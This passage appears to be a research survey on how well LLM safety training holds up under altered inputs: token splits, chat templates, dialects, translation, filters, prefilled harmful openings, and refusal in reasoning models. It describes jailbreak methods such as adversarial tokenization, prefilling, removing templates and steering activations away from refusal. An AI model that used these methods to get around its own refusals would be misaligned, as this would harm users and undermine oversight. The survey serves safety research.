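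*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers a possible explanation of how models read text given as single characters. They rebuild representations of whole words internally, helped by attention among the characters of each word in the early layers. The rebuilt words causally affected the models' later reasoning.

Jain and colleagues measured how this develops during training. They took the internal state of OLMo 2 7B at the last token of a coding problem and subtracted the state under the standard split from the state under an alternative one:

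dᵤ = hᵤ − h₀,

where h₀ belongs to the standard split and hᵤ to alternative u. If the splits were fully equivalent, every dᵤ would be zero. As pretraining went on, the average difference shrank in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and it grew in the final layer. Success on coding problems with alternative splits rose gradually during pretraining and then jumped with supervised fine-tuning, but it stayed below success with standard splits at every stage. Jain and colleagues describe the equivalence as substantial but incomplete. It also rose in step with the model's general coding ability, so it may not be a separate skill.

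Most of this research used English, where models do best. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered scores by an average of 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, 11% on Qwen3 8B and 10% on Gemma 3 12B. Most of the loss remained when they used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the standard one, so the position of the breaks matters as well as the extra length that unusual splits tend to add. These splits can also occur in ordinary use, for example when a developer replaces a model's tokeniser to suit another language.

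Two of the 2026 studies measure more directly how well a newly fine-tuned skill survives a change in how text is split into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 1,100 English exam questions, each repeated 30 times in its standard split. Averaged across languages, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on standard splits and 1.9 points on random ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. When they trained on 30 varied splits of each question instead, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on standard splits and 3.0 on random ones. These gains are all small, so the proportions are rough.

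Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found a much bigger loss. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama on word puzzles, such as counting the letters in a word. It scored 94% on standard splits and 29.8 points less on random ones. Fine-tuning on varied splits removed nearly all of that loss without lowering the score on standard splits. These puzzles depend on the letters inside each token, so they are probably more sensitive to splitting than most tasks. An eight-billion-weight Llama that was given ten solved puzzles in its prompt instead of fine-tuning also lost about 14 points. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the task, although the difference in model size prevents an exact comparison.

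Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) found in *Adversarial Tokenization* that splitting a harmful request into different tokens can weaken refusal, even though the text stays the same. Models keep much of their ordinary ability when the split changes, so a failure to understand the request probably doesn't explain all of the weakening. The result fits better with a model that understands the request but does not give the fine-tuned response.

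### Missing and mismatched templates

Users also don't see the chat template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that many models' safety decisions rely largely on information gathered at the template tokens between the request and the reply. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, reported that open models of that time refused less often when the template's markers were missing, and that using another model's template usually had a much smaller effect. Perhaps the fine-tuned behaviour depends more on some sign that a new speaker's turn has begun than on the exact markers used in fine-tuning. That would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that a plain question-and-answer layout worked nearly as well as a chat template.

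Changing the template can also limit the harm that later fine-tuning does. Training a chat model further on harmless material, such as maths problems, often weakens its refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) examined this in Llama models fine-tuned on school maths. Refusals weakened when the researchers used the same template for training and testing. Testing with a different template often reduced the damage while keeping some of the improvement in maths. Training without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards worked best. The new tendency to comply was therefore tied more closely to the training template than the new maths skill was.

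*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. It used the same harmless training examples in every run and varied only the share presented in a chat template, from none to all. As the share rose, the trained model complied with more harmful requests, while its usefulness changed much less. Models trained on a mix of the two formats were safer than those trained only with the template, but never safer than those trained without it. Since the content of the examples stayed the same, the difference in safety came from their format.

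## Studies of dialect and regional language

A dialect changes the words themselves, unlike a new template or token split. Most people who write in dialect are using their ordinary language, not trying to attack the model. If fine-tuned behaviour weakens in dialect, the model may give these users less careful answers than it gives others, refuse them more often, or judge them less favourably.

Dialects are rare in training data. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove so much of it. The bias continues into fine-tuning, where reward models, which score a model's replies during reinforcement learning, were about 4% less accurate on text in African American English. A dialect can therefore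 be unfamiliar to the base model too, so a failure to understand is harder to rule out than with light typing errors.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how dialect affects refusals. Haq and Saldías reported a "dialect jailbreak", while Qingyang Xu found that rewriting a harmful request in dialect rarely stops a model from refusing it.

### Harmless prompts in African American and Singapore English

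Haq and Saldías tested two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, on 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Each prompt was the start of a Wikipedia sentence, such as "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of", and followed an instruction to respond in one sentence. The instruction had six versions. Three were in standard English and said that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. The other three stated no identity and were in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. The Wikipedia fragment was always in standard English.

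The experiment produced over 24,000 responses. Qwen never refused, so the results on refusal come only from Gemma:

| Instruction | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |
| Standard English, user says he is white | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Standard English, user says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| Standard English, no identity | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
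| African American English, no identity | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singapore English, no identity | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect reduces the probability of refusal to near zero, but this is true mainly in comparison with the versions that state an identity. African American English led to 19 more refusals than the plain instruction, a difference small enough to be chance. Their statistical model treats the plain instruction as the white version of "implicit dialect", so much of the drop it attributes to dialect comes from leaving out the identity statement.

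Singapore English is different, because its fall from 100 refusals to 18 is too large to be chance. But each dialect had only one wording. The Singapore version was "You write one short sentence answer for this prompt can:" with a short opening phrase before it, and the plain version was "Write a short one-sentence response to this prompt:". Another wording in standard English might have changed the count just as much. Separating the effect of dialect from that of wording would take several instructions in each variety, preferably written by native speakers. Haq and Saldías instead drafted theirs with a language model's help and checked them against descriptions of the dialects.

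Most of the refusals had little to do with safety. In 98% of them, Gemma asked for the full prompt or more context, which is a fairly reasonable response to half a sentence. Haq and Saldías count these replies because the user still doesn't get the sentence he asked for, and they argue that real confusion about the prompt wouldn't depend on the user's race. This is a good argument about stated identity, which clearly affected Gemma, but it doesn't show that dialect turns off a safety behaviour. In all three versions without a stated identity, outright refusals were too rare to show any difference.

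Dialect also made the replies slightly more likely to portray their subjects negatively. An automatic classifier estimated that the probability of a negative portrayal was 0.016 higher for Singapore English and 0.006 higher for African American English than for the plain instruction. Haq and Saldías see this as weaker protection for dialect speakers, though few readers would notice such a small difference in a single reply.

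### Plainly harmful requests in Chinese varieties

*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The study covered Shanghainese and Cantonese, which have millions of speakers, and classical Chinese, a historical written form not used in everyday speech. Linguists often treat Shanghainese and Cantonese as separate languages, so the experiment falls somewhere between a study of dialect and a study of translation.

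Of the 1,800 evaluations, half used requests without any optimisation. These were in English, in Mandarin, or in a direct translation into one of the three varieties. The English and Mandarin conditions ran three times, once alongside each variety. The success rates were:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| English (three runs) | 2%, 0%, 2% | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Mandarin (three runs) | 2%, 6%, 2% | 2%, 2%, 2% |
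| Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |
| Shanghainese | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | 2% | 0% |

Translation into the three varieties succeeded 9 times in 300, compared with 8 times for Mandarin and 5 for English. The highest rate was 8%, or four requests out of 50, for classical Chinese on DeepSeek-Reasoner. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so classical Chinese might have a modest effect on that model that the study could not detect. The result could also be due to chance, since the Mandarin runs on GPT-4o varied between one success and three.

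The other half of the evaluations used optimised prompting, and success rose to between 98% and 100% in every condition, including standard Mandarin. A further test in English reached 100%. Optimisation, not the language variety, therefore explains nearly all of the success. Earlier research reported that models were vulnerable to classical Chinese, but it had combined the language with optimised prompts. Without a control that applies the same optimisation in a standard language, researchers can easily attribute the optimisation's effect to the dialect.

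GPT-4o judged the replies, most of them in translation, and was also one of the models under test. When a second judge from another company rescored a sample, the success rate fell from 100% to 88.8% for optimised prompts and from 3.3% to 2.0% for the rest, so the large gap doesn't depend on the judge. The quality of the translations is harder to assess. A language model wrote the Shanghainese and Cantonese requests, which may have been closer to Mandarin than what a native speaker would write.

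### Why both results can hold

The two studies measured different things. Haq and Saldías used mostly harmless prompts, so fewer refusals in their study means less over-refusal, which is usually an improvement. Xu used plainly harmful requests and measured the attack success rate. If refusal depends on a threshold, Xu's requests were probably so far above it that translation alone could not bring them below it. Gemma's requests for context may not have depended on that threshold.

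Haq and Saldías put only the instruction into dialect and left the sensitive topic in standard English, while Xu translated the whole request. The largest differences on Gemma came from stated identity, which Xu did not vary. A model could easily ask fewer questions about a harmless fragment when the instruction is in Singapore English and still refuse almost every plainly harmful request in Shanghainese.

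Neither study covers ambiguous requests that a model refuses only some of the time, for which dialect seems most likely to matter. Neither tested harmful requests in African American or Singapore English, which Haq and Saldías suggest for future research. A better test would have native speakers write harmful and harmless requests in dialect and in standard language, in several wordings, and would run each version the same number of times.

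### Judgments about people who write in dialect

Besides refusal, developers try to train models to avoid racial stereotypes, and here there is stronger evidence that the effect of fine-tuning doesn't extend to prompts in dialect. The best-known study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

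Their method, matched guise probing, adapts an old experiment in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard English. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model would continue with a particular adjective. For adjective a, tweets xᵢ and their standard versions yᵢ, the average difference is

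q(a) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(a | xᵢ) / p(a | yᵢ) ].

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. Race never appears in the text. A second version of the test used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but closer to real use, and the results were broadly the same.

The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

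To study the effect of fine-tuning, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. They rated how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named African Americans, human feedback raised the average from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt only included their dialect, human feedback did not significantly change how the model judged people who wrote in it (−1.15 without feedback and −1.03 with it).

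This doesn't look like a failure to understand the dialect, because larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice. The researchers also tested noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard English equally. On that account, the fine-tuned disposition had only ever covered explicit mentions of race, so dialect did not undo it.

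GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Aligning to What?*, where they did the preference training themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models' associations with named racial groups changed noticeably, but their associations with dialect kept the same general pattern, whichever of three training methods the researchers used on Llama 3. Training on preference examples machine-translated into African American English didn't change that pattern either.

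Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 showed a different pattern from the one Hofmann and colleagues described. It associated both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. Meta's own fine-tuned version, which had far more training than Barnhart and colleagues could carry out, came closer to treating the dialects alike in some respects but associated nearly every trait more with standard English. So longer training may change these associations without making them fair.

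*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model scored the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. Despite fine-tuning meant to make them helpful and harmless, all three models still rated African American English lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when the prompt showed both versions of a tweet together. This wider gap matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

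Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect made the bias worse, which they present as the opposite of Hofmann's finding. But the two tests aren't quite equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and gave no text in its dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and included the tweet. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favourably without learning to do the same when their dialect is named.

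The largest test uses invented texts instead of tweets. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, which labelled 35 pairs of short texts, each pair expressing the same content in the two dialects. Overall, it concludes that models used for this kind of labelling repeat racial stereotypes.

### Filters outside the model

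Commercial services often run a separate filter that checks a request before or after the model handles it. When the filter blocks something, the user may see a refusal that the model didn't write. Haq and Saldías avoided this by running open models on their own machines. Xu used hosted services, so some of the refusals in that study might have come from a filter.

Filters respond to dialect in their own ways, as Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found in an audit of safety systems for image generators. They took 4,616 image descriptions in standard English, of which 2,216 were harmful, and had a language model translate each into five dialects: African American, Chicano, Singapore, Indian and Jamaican English. They then ran all of them through three filters that read the text of a request. The results for African American English show how differently the filters behave:

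| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged, standard → dialect | Harmless prompts flagged, standard → dialect |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% → 88.1% | 15.6% → 32.4% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% → 52.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 30.0% → 26.9% | 0.2% → 0.1% |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard flagged more prompts, both harmful and harmless, while OpenAI's filter missed more of the harmful ones. Catching more harmful prompts is an improvement by itself, although Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard's higher rate on them as over-flagging. LatentGuard also flagged harmless prompts about twice as often, which is a problem for harmless users.

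The effect also depends on the dialect, so a single score for all dialects would hide large differences. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English but only 8.0% in Jamaican English, fewer than in standard English. Indian English made little difference to any of the filters.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate model's numerical representation of each prompt had shifted as far as it did when the prompt was written in dialect. On NSFW-T, typos matched to African American English lowered detection of harmful prompts by 3.8 points, while the dialect itself raised it by 16.5 points, so the filter must be responding to something specific about the dialect.

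The same control is less convincing for OpenAI's filter. Matched typos accounted for 1.2 of the 3.1 points the filter lost on African American English and 2.8 of the 4.6 points it lost on Jamaican English, so general sensitivity to unfamiliar text could explain a good part of that loss. The filter also detected only 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German, but Kim and colleagues did not report matched typos for German.

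Without a filter, dialect barely changed how harmful the generated images were. Most of the problem therefore arises in the components that process the text, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to those components' training data. NSFW-T is itself a small language model fine-tuned to classify text. When they fine-tuned the same kind of model on standard English alone, its false alarm rates on dialect and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect made up 1% of the training examples, the difference fell below 0.2 points. This was an easy test, because the harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections and the filter could probably tell them apart by style. Even so, it directly demonstrates that the range of language in fine-tuning data can determine where a learned behaviour holds.

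### Translation into languages with little training data

Translation changes the input more than dialect does. It replaces nearly every word, and many languages appear too rarely in pretraining data for the model to process them well. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviewed 50 studies of safety in such languages and found that safety training in English transfers to them unreliably.

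In the best-known result, from 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. Mixing several languages in one prompt, much as people in many multilingual communities do in ordinary conversation, worked 40% of the time on GPT-4 and 67% on GPT-3.5. The problem also appears in newer models. The review cites a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people.

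Some of these failures probably occur because models understand the language poorly. One study in the review found that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with less training text, and that safety training helps mainly in languages well represented in pretraining. Many benchmarks in this area also rely on prompts translated from English, and translation can change what a request means.

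A model can also look safe because it understands a language poorly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model without safety training in Hausa "refused" all 500 harmful prompts in that language, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and it often failed to engage with the text. The scoring rules in *AfriGuard* (2026) give a low safety rating to a reply that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic.

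Translating a prompt can also remove over-refusal. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared neutral prompts about different groups of people in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. The prompts were harmless, so the model behaved better in Swahili. More than 60% of the English refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the researchers suspect that particular English words triggered them. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language, so not every widely used model is this sensitive to English wording.

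## Measurements of how far refusal training changes a model's output

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where refusal training affects a reply. They found most of the effect in the first few tokens, which is the shallow alignment mentioned earlier. If they are right, a typo may only need to change the first token or two of a reply to undo a refusal.

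### The gap between trained and base models

Qi and colleagues compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their chat versions. For each of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, they generated a harmful answer using a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At each position in the answer, they gave the chat model and its base model the request and the answer up to that point, and compared what the two models predicted next.

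Their measure was KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another. For request x and answer y, the divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. To get a feel for the scale, suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model gives one of them a probability of 97% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.8. If they give it 60% and 55%, the divergence is about 0.005.

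Because the text was a harmful answer, the comparison also tested whether the chat models tended to recover by breaking off partway and refusing. A model with that tendency would keep making different predictions from its base model well into the answer. For both Llama and Gemma, though, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change makes the model safer, so the researchers also tested how much the opening words of an answer affect its harmfulness. Without a supplied opening, the base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answer with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. For the base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

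A model can learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Fine-tuning then has to teach it little more than how to begin. The chat models' openings were very uniform. Llama's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The reverse also worked. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique known as prefilling, Llama's chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

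Perhaps the best evidence that the opening tokens matter causally comes from further fine-tuning. Training Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples changed its first few tokens the most, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a related test, fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak penalty on changes to later ones gave a final rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

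### Suppressing a reply through its first token

A short calculation shows how a model can look safe after so small a change. Let h be a harmful reply and h₁ its first token. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Refusal training is meant to make this product small, which it can do by reducing either factor. Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model never gives the reply by itself and passes any test that only sends it harmful requests. But if something else produces the first token, the model completes the reply with probability 1.

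This also helps explain why resampling a clean request accounted for so much of the apparent effect of random noise. Each new sample is another chance to draw an unusual first token, after which refusal training does little to prevent a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues make the same argument about attacks that sample many replies under varied settings. These attacks succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests against Llama's chat model.

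### Why training changes mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training examples leave out. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, so supervised fine-tuning never teaches a model to recover from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

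Preference training differs slightly because its rejected replies can include full harmful answers. The two-factor calculation still applies, since the model can make a whole rejected answer improbable by lowering the probability of its first token.

Supervised fine-tuning covers every token of an example refusal, yet the later tokens change little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof of why this happens, based on how predictable those tokens already are. The paper uses "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. Formally, the proof assumes that for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model gives the next token of the training reply a probability above 1 − ε.

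Training on a token the model already expects changes the model very little. If the model assigns the correct token probability p, the usual training loss is −log p. As the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p. This rate is 0.9 at p = 0.1 but 0.01 at p = 0.99. Training therefore has a large effect on the unexpected first tokens of a refusal and very little on the predictable ones that follow. Lyu and colleagues prove, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that the later predictions remain close to the base model's after each update, so the next update has little effect on them either.

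The proof covers only training that moves the model's weights a limited distance, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of updates grows. Its assumption about near-certain tokens also doesn't strictly hold. When the researchers measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 pairs of refusals and harmful answers, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. They reasonably point out that this is high for ordinary prose, which can continue in many equivalent ways, and say the result supports a weaker version of their assumption. But at p = 0.5 the rate is still half its maximum. The proof therefore explains why training should have the strongest effect at the start, but doesn't show that the effect should nearly vanish later.

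*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) located the points in a reply where a model is highly uncertain about the next token. These were mostly near the start for harmful requests, but spread more evenly for ordinary ones. If training has the most effect where a model is uncertain, this gives some independent support for the idea that refusal training acts early in a reply.

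Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training starts to change the whole reply but doesn't finish, because of how training is structured. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive a training signal from many parts of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own part. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones.

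They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. The count is lower late in the reply, where I would expect an unfinished change to show up most clearly.

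The existence of such tokens proves little. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so any change that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the fine-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may not come from safety training.

Results from diffusion language models cast doubt on explanations that depend on writing from left to right. These models begin with an empty reply and can fill in its tokens in various orders. *A2D* (2025) measured KL divergence in two of them, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, and found that it was high in the earliest steps and soon fell, whatever order the models used. Bach and colleagues' account doesn't extend easily to these models, but Lyu and colleagues' might, since tokens filled in early make the remaining ones more predictable.

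In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat a model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. They assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one. Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated training brings a refusal state as close to absorbing as desired.

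In their worked example, the model starts with a 0.7 probability of staying in the refusal state. Training round t adds 0.081 × 0.9ᵗ to that probability, and the theorem requires 65 rounds to bring it within 0.01 of certainty. But the formula alone gives 0.999 after five rounds and more than 1 after six, so the researchers have to rescale the probabilities. They also argue that combining several models can make up for shallower training in each. These results describe an idealised process and don't show how deep refusal goes in any actual model.

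The assumption that a model keeps refusing once it has started also looks too strong. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama 2's chat model and Gemma 2 9B continued with harmful content more than 75% of the time. This shows that a safe opening offers limited protection, but not that models often abandon refusals unprompted, because the researchers supplied the harmful passage.

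### Output depth and input coverage

The connection to misspelled requests is now fairly easy to state. Let r be the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal, and c the probability that it complies when it opens in any other way. If a reply that opens with a refusal never turns into compliance, then

P(compliance) = (1 − r) × c.

Output depth keeps c low, while input coverage keeps r high when the form of the request changes. The following figures are invented, but they show how the two properties combine on a misspelled request:

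| | Broad coverage (r = 99%) | Narrow coverage (r = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow effect (c = 90%) | 0.9% comply | 36% comply |
| Deep effect (c = 5%) | 0.05% comply | 2% comply |

A model with broad coverage can seem safe despite a shallow effect, and a deep effect can compensate for narrow coverage. The table is simplified, because the misspelled request stays in the model's context while it writes the rest of its reply, so a typo may raise c as well as lower r. A model that has learned to recover from harmful openings only after correctly spelled requests might not recover after misspelled ones.

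Refusal training can have a shallow effect on a model's output and still withstand some small input changes. The effect is shallow in Llama 2's chat model by Qi and colleagues' measurements, yet the model kept all its refusals when Lin and colleagues added a trailing space to the chat template. Random character changes did weaken its refusals, so the training's coverage isn't broad in general.

To extend the effect of refusal training deeper into the reply, Qi and colleagues further trained the same model on safety recovery examples, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks using five-token harmful openings fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. For attacks that add an optimised string to the request, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same benchmark. Greater depth therefore helped against altered inputs too, but much less than against altered openings.

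*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* proposes that random character noise weakens refusal because a changed character may produce a token sequence that still carries the request's meaning but lies outside the safety training data. The study measured only whether models complied, so its results can't show whether r fell or c rose.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 2026) come closer to measuring both depth and coverage. They trained three models with eight or nine billion weights and no working refusals on preference pairs in order of difficulty. Compared with ordinary DPO, this extended the effect of training beyond the first few tokens. It also lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar benchmarks by an average of 13.6 percentage points. But those benchmarks contained new harmful requests, not altered copies of familiar ones. And because depth and coverage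 improved together, the experiment can't show whether one caused the other.

No published study appears to have measured both output depth and refusal when requests are misspelled, written in dialect or tokenised differently. A direct test would estimate r and c on the same model for clean requests and misspelled copies. If only r changed, better coverage would be the obvious remedy, though greater depth would limit the damage.

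### Newer and larger models

Most of the measurements above come from open models with seven to nine billion weights, released in 2023 or 2024. Some related accounts hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, regard these accounts as hypotheses about particular models, not settled explanations.

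Some newer models do show the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025 that the researchers describe as deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. When they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the reply, its refusal rate rose back above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Claude could evidently still detect that the content was harmful but needed something to trigger the refusal.

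Neither a model's size nor its age predicts its resistance to attacks very well. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, using attacks on the request and on the start of the reply. The newest Qwen models were much safer than their predecessors, but three models from other developers, released between July and September 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was over a year old.

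Two studies from late 2026 suggest that a shallow effect comes from particular training methods and is not inevitable in language models. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a reasoning model that diverged strongly from its base model throughout its reasoning and answer on safety prompts, but very little on general ones. A model that had only learned a new writing style would probably diverge on both.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before making a decision. The effect of training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. The reply therefore still depends heavily on one point, the decision, which now comes after the assessment.

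Outsiders generally can't repeat these measurements on the leading commercial models, because they would need the predictions of both the base model and the finished one.

### Refusal in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its first token isn't the start of a refusal or an answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied where four open models decide whether to refuse. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was also explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

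For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the model decides before it starts reasoning, answers from the same chain should vary about as much as answers from different chains. These are the average standard deviations:

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same chain of thought |
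|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop comes from the smaller sample, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25 even if the reasoning has no influence. But sample size can't explain why variation nearly disappeared in GPT-OSS-20B, or why, on some prompts, some chains always led to refusal and others always led to compliance.

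Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue from there. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled by the end of the first sentence. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which was trained on outputs from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

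A model can therefore reason at length and still have a shallow refusal, with the decisive tokens now at the start of its reasoning. The researchers suggest that imitation may teach the form of deliberation without its function. However, GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the distilled model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The prompts were chosen because their outcomes varied, and the models may respond differently to clearer requests.

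Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal state and applied it at each token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The poorly aligned models apparently detected that the request was harmful but then failed to act on this. The researchers trained the probe only on final tokens, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning may be less reliable.

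These findings are compatible if an early sentence can settle the outcome before the probe detects any change. Neither study tested this.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the influence of the written reasoning from that of the model's internal state. They used the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed its internal activity away from refusal, along a direction associated with refusing, and varied what happened to the reasoning:

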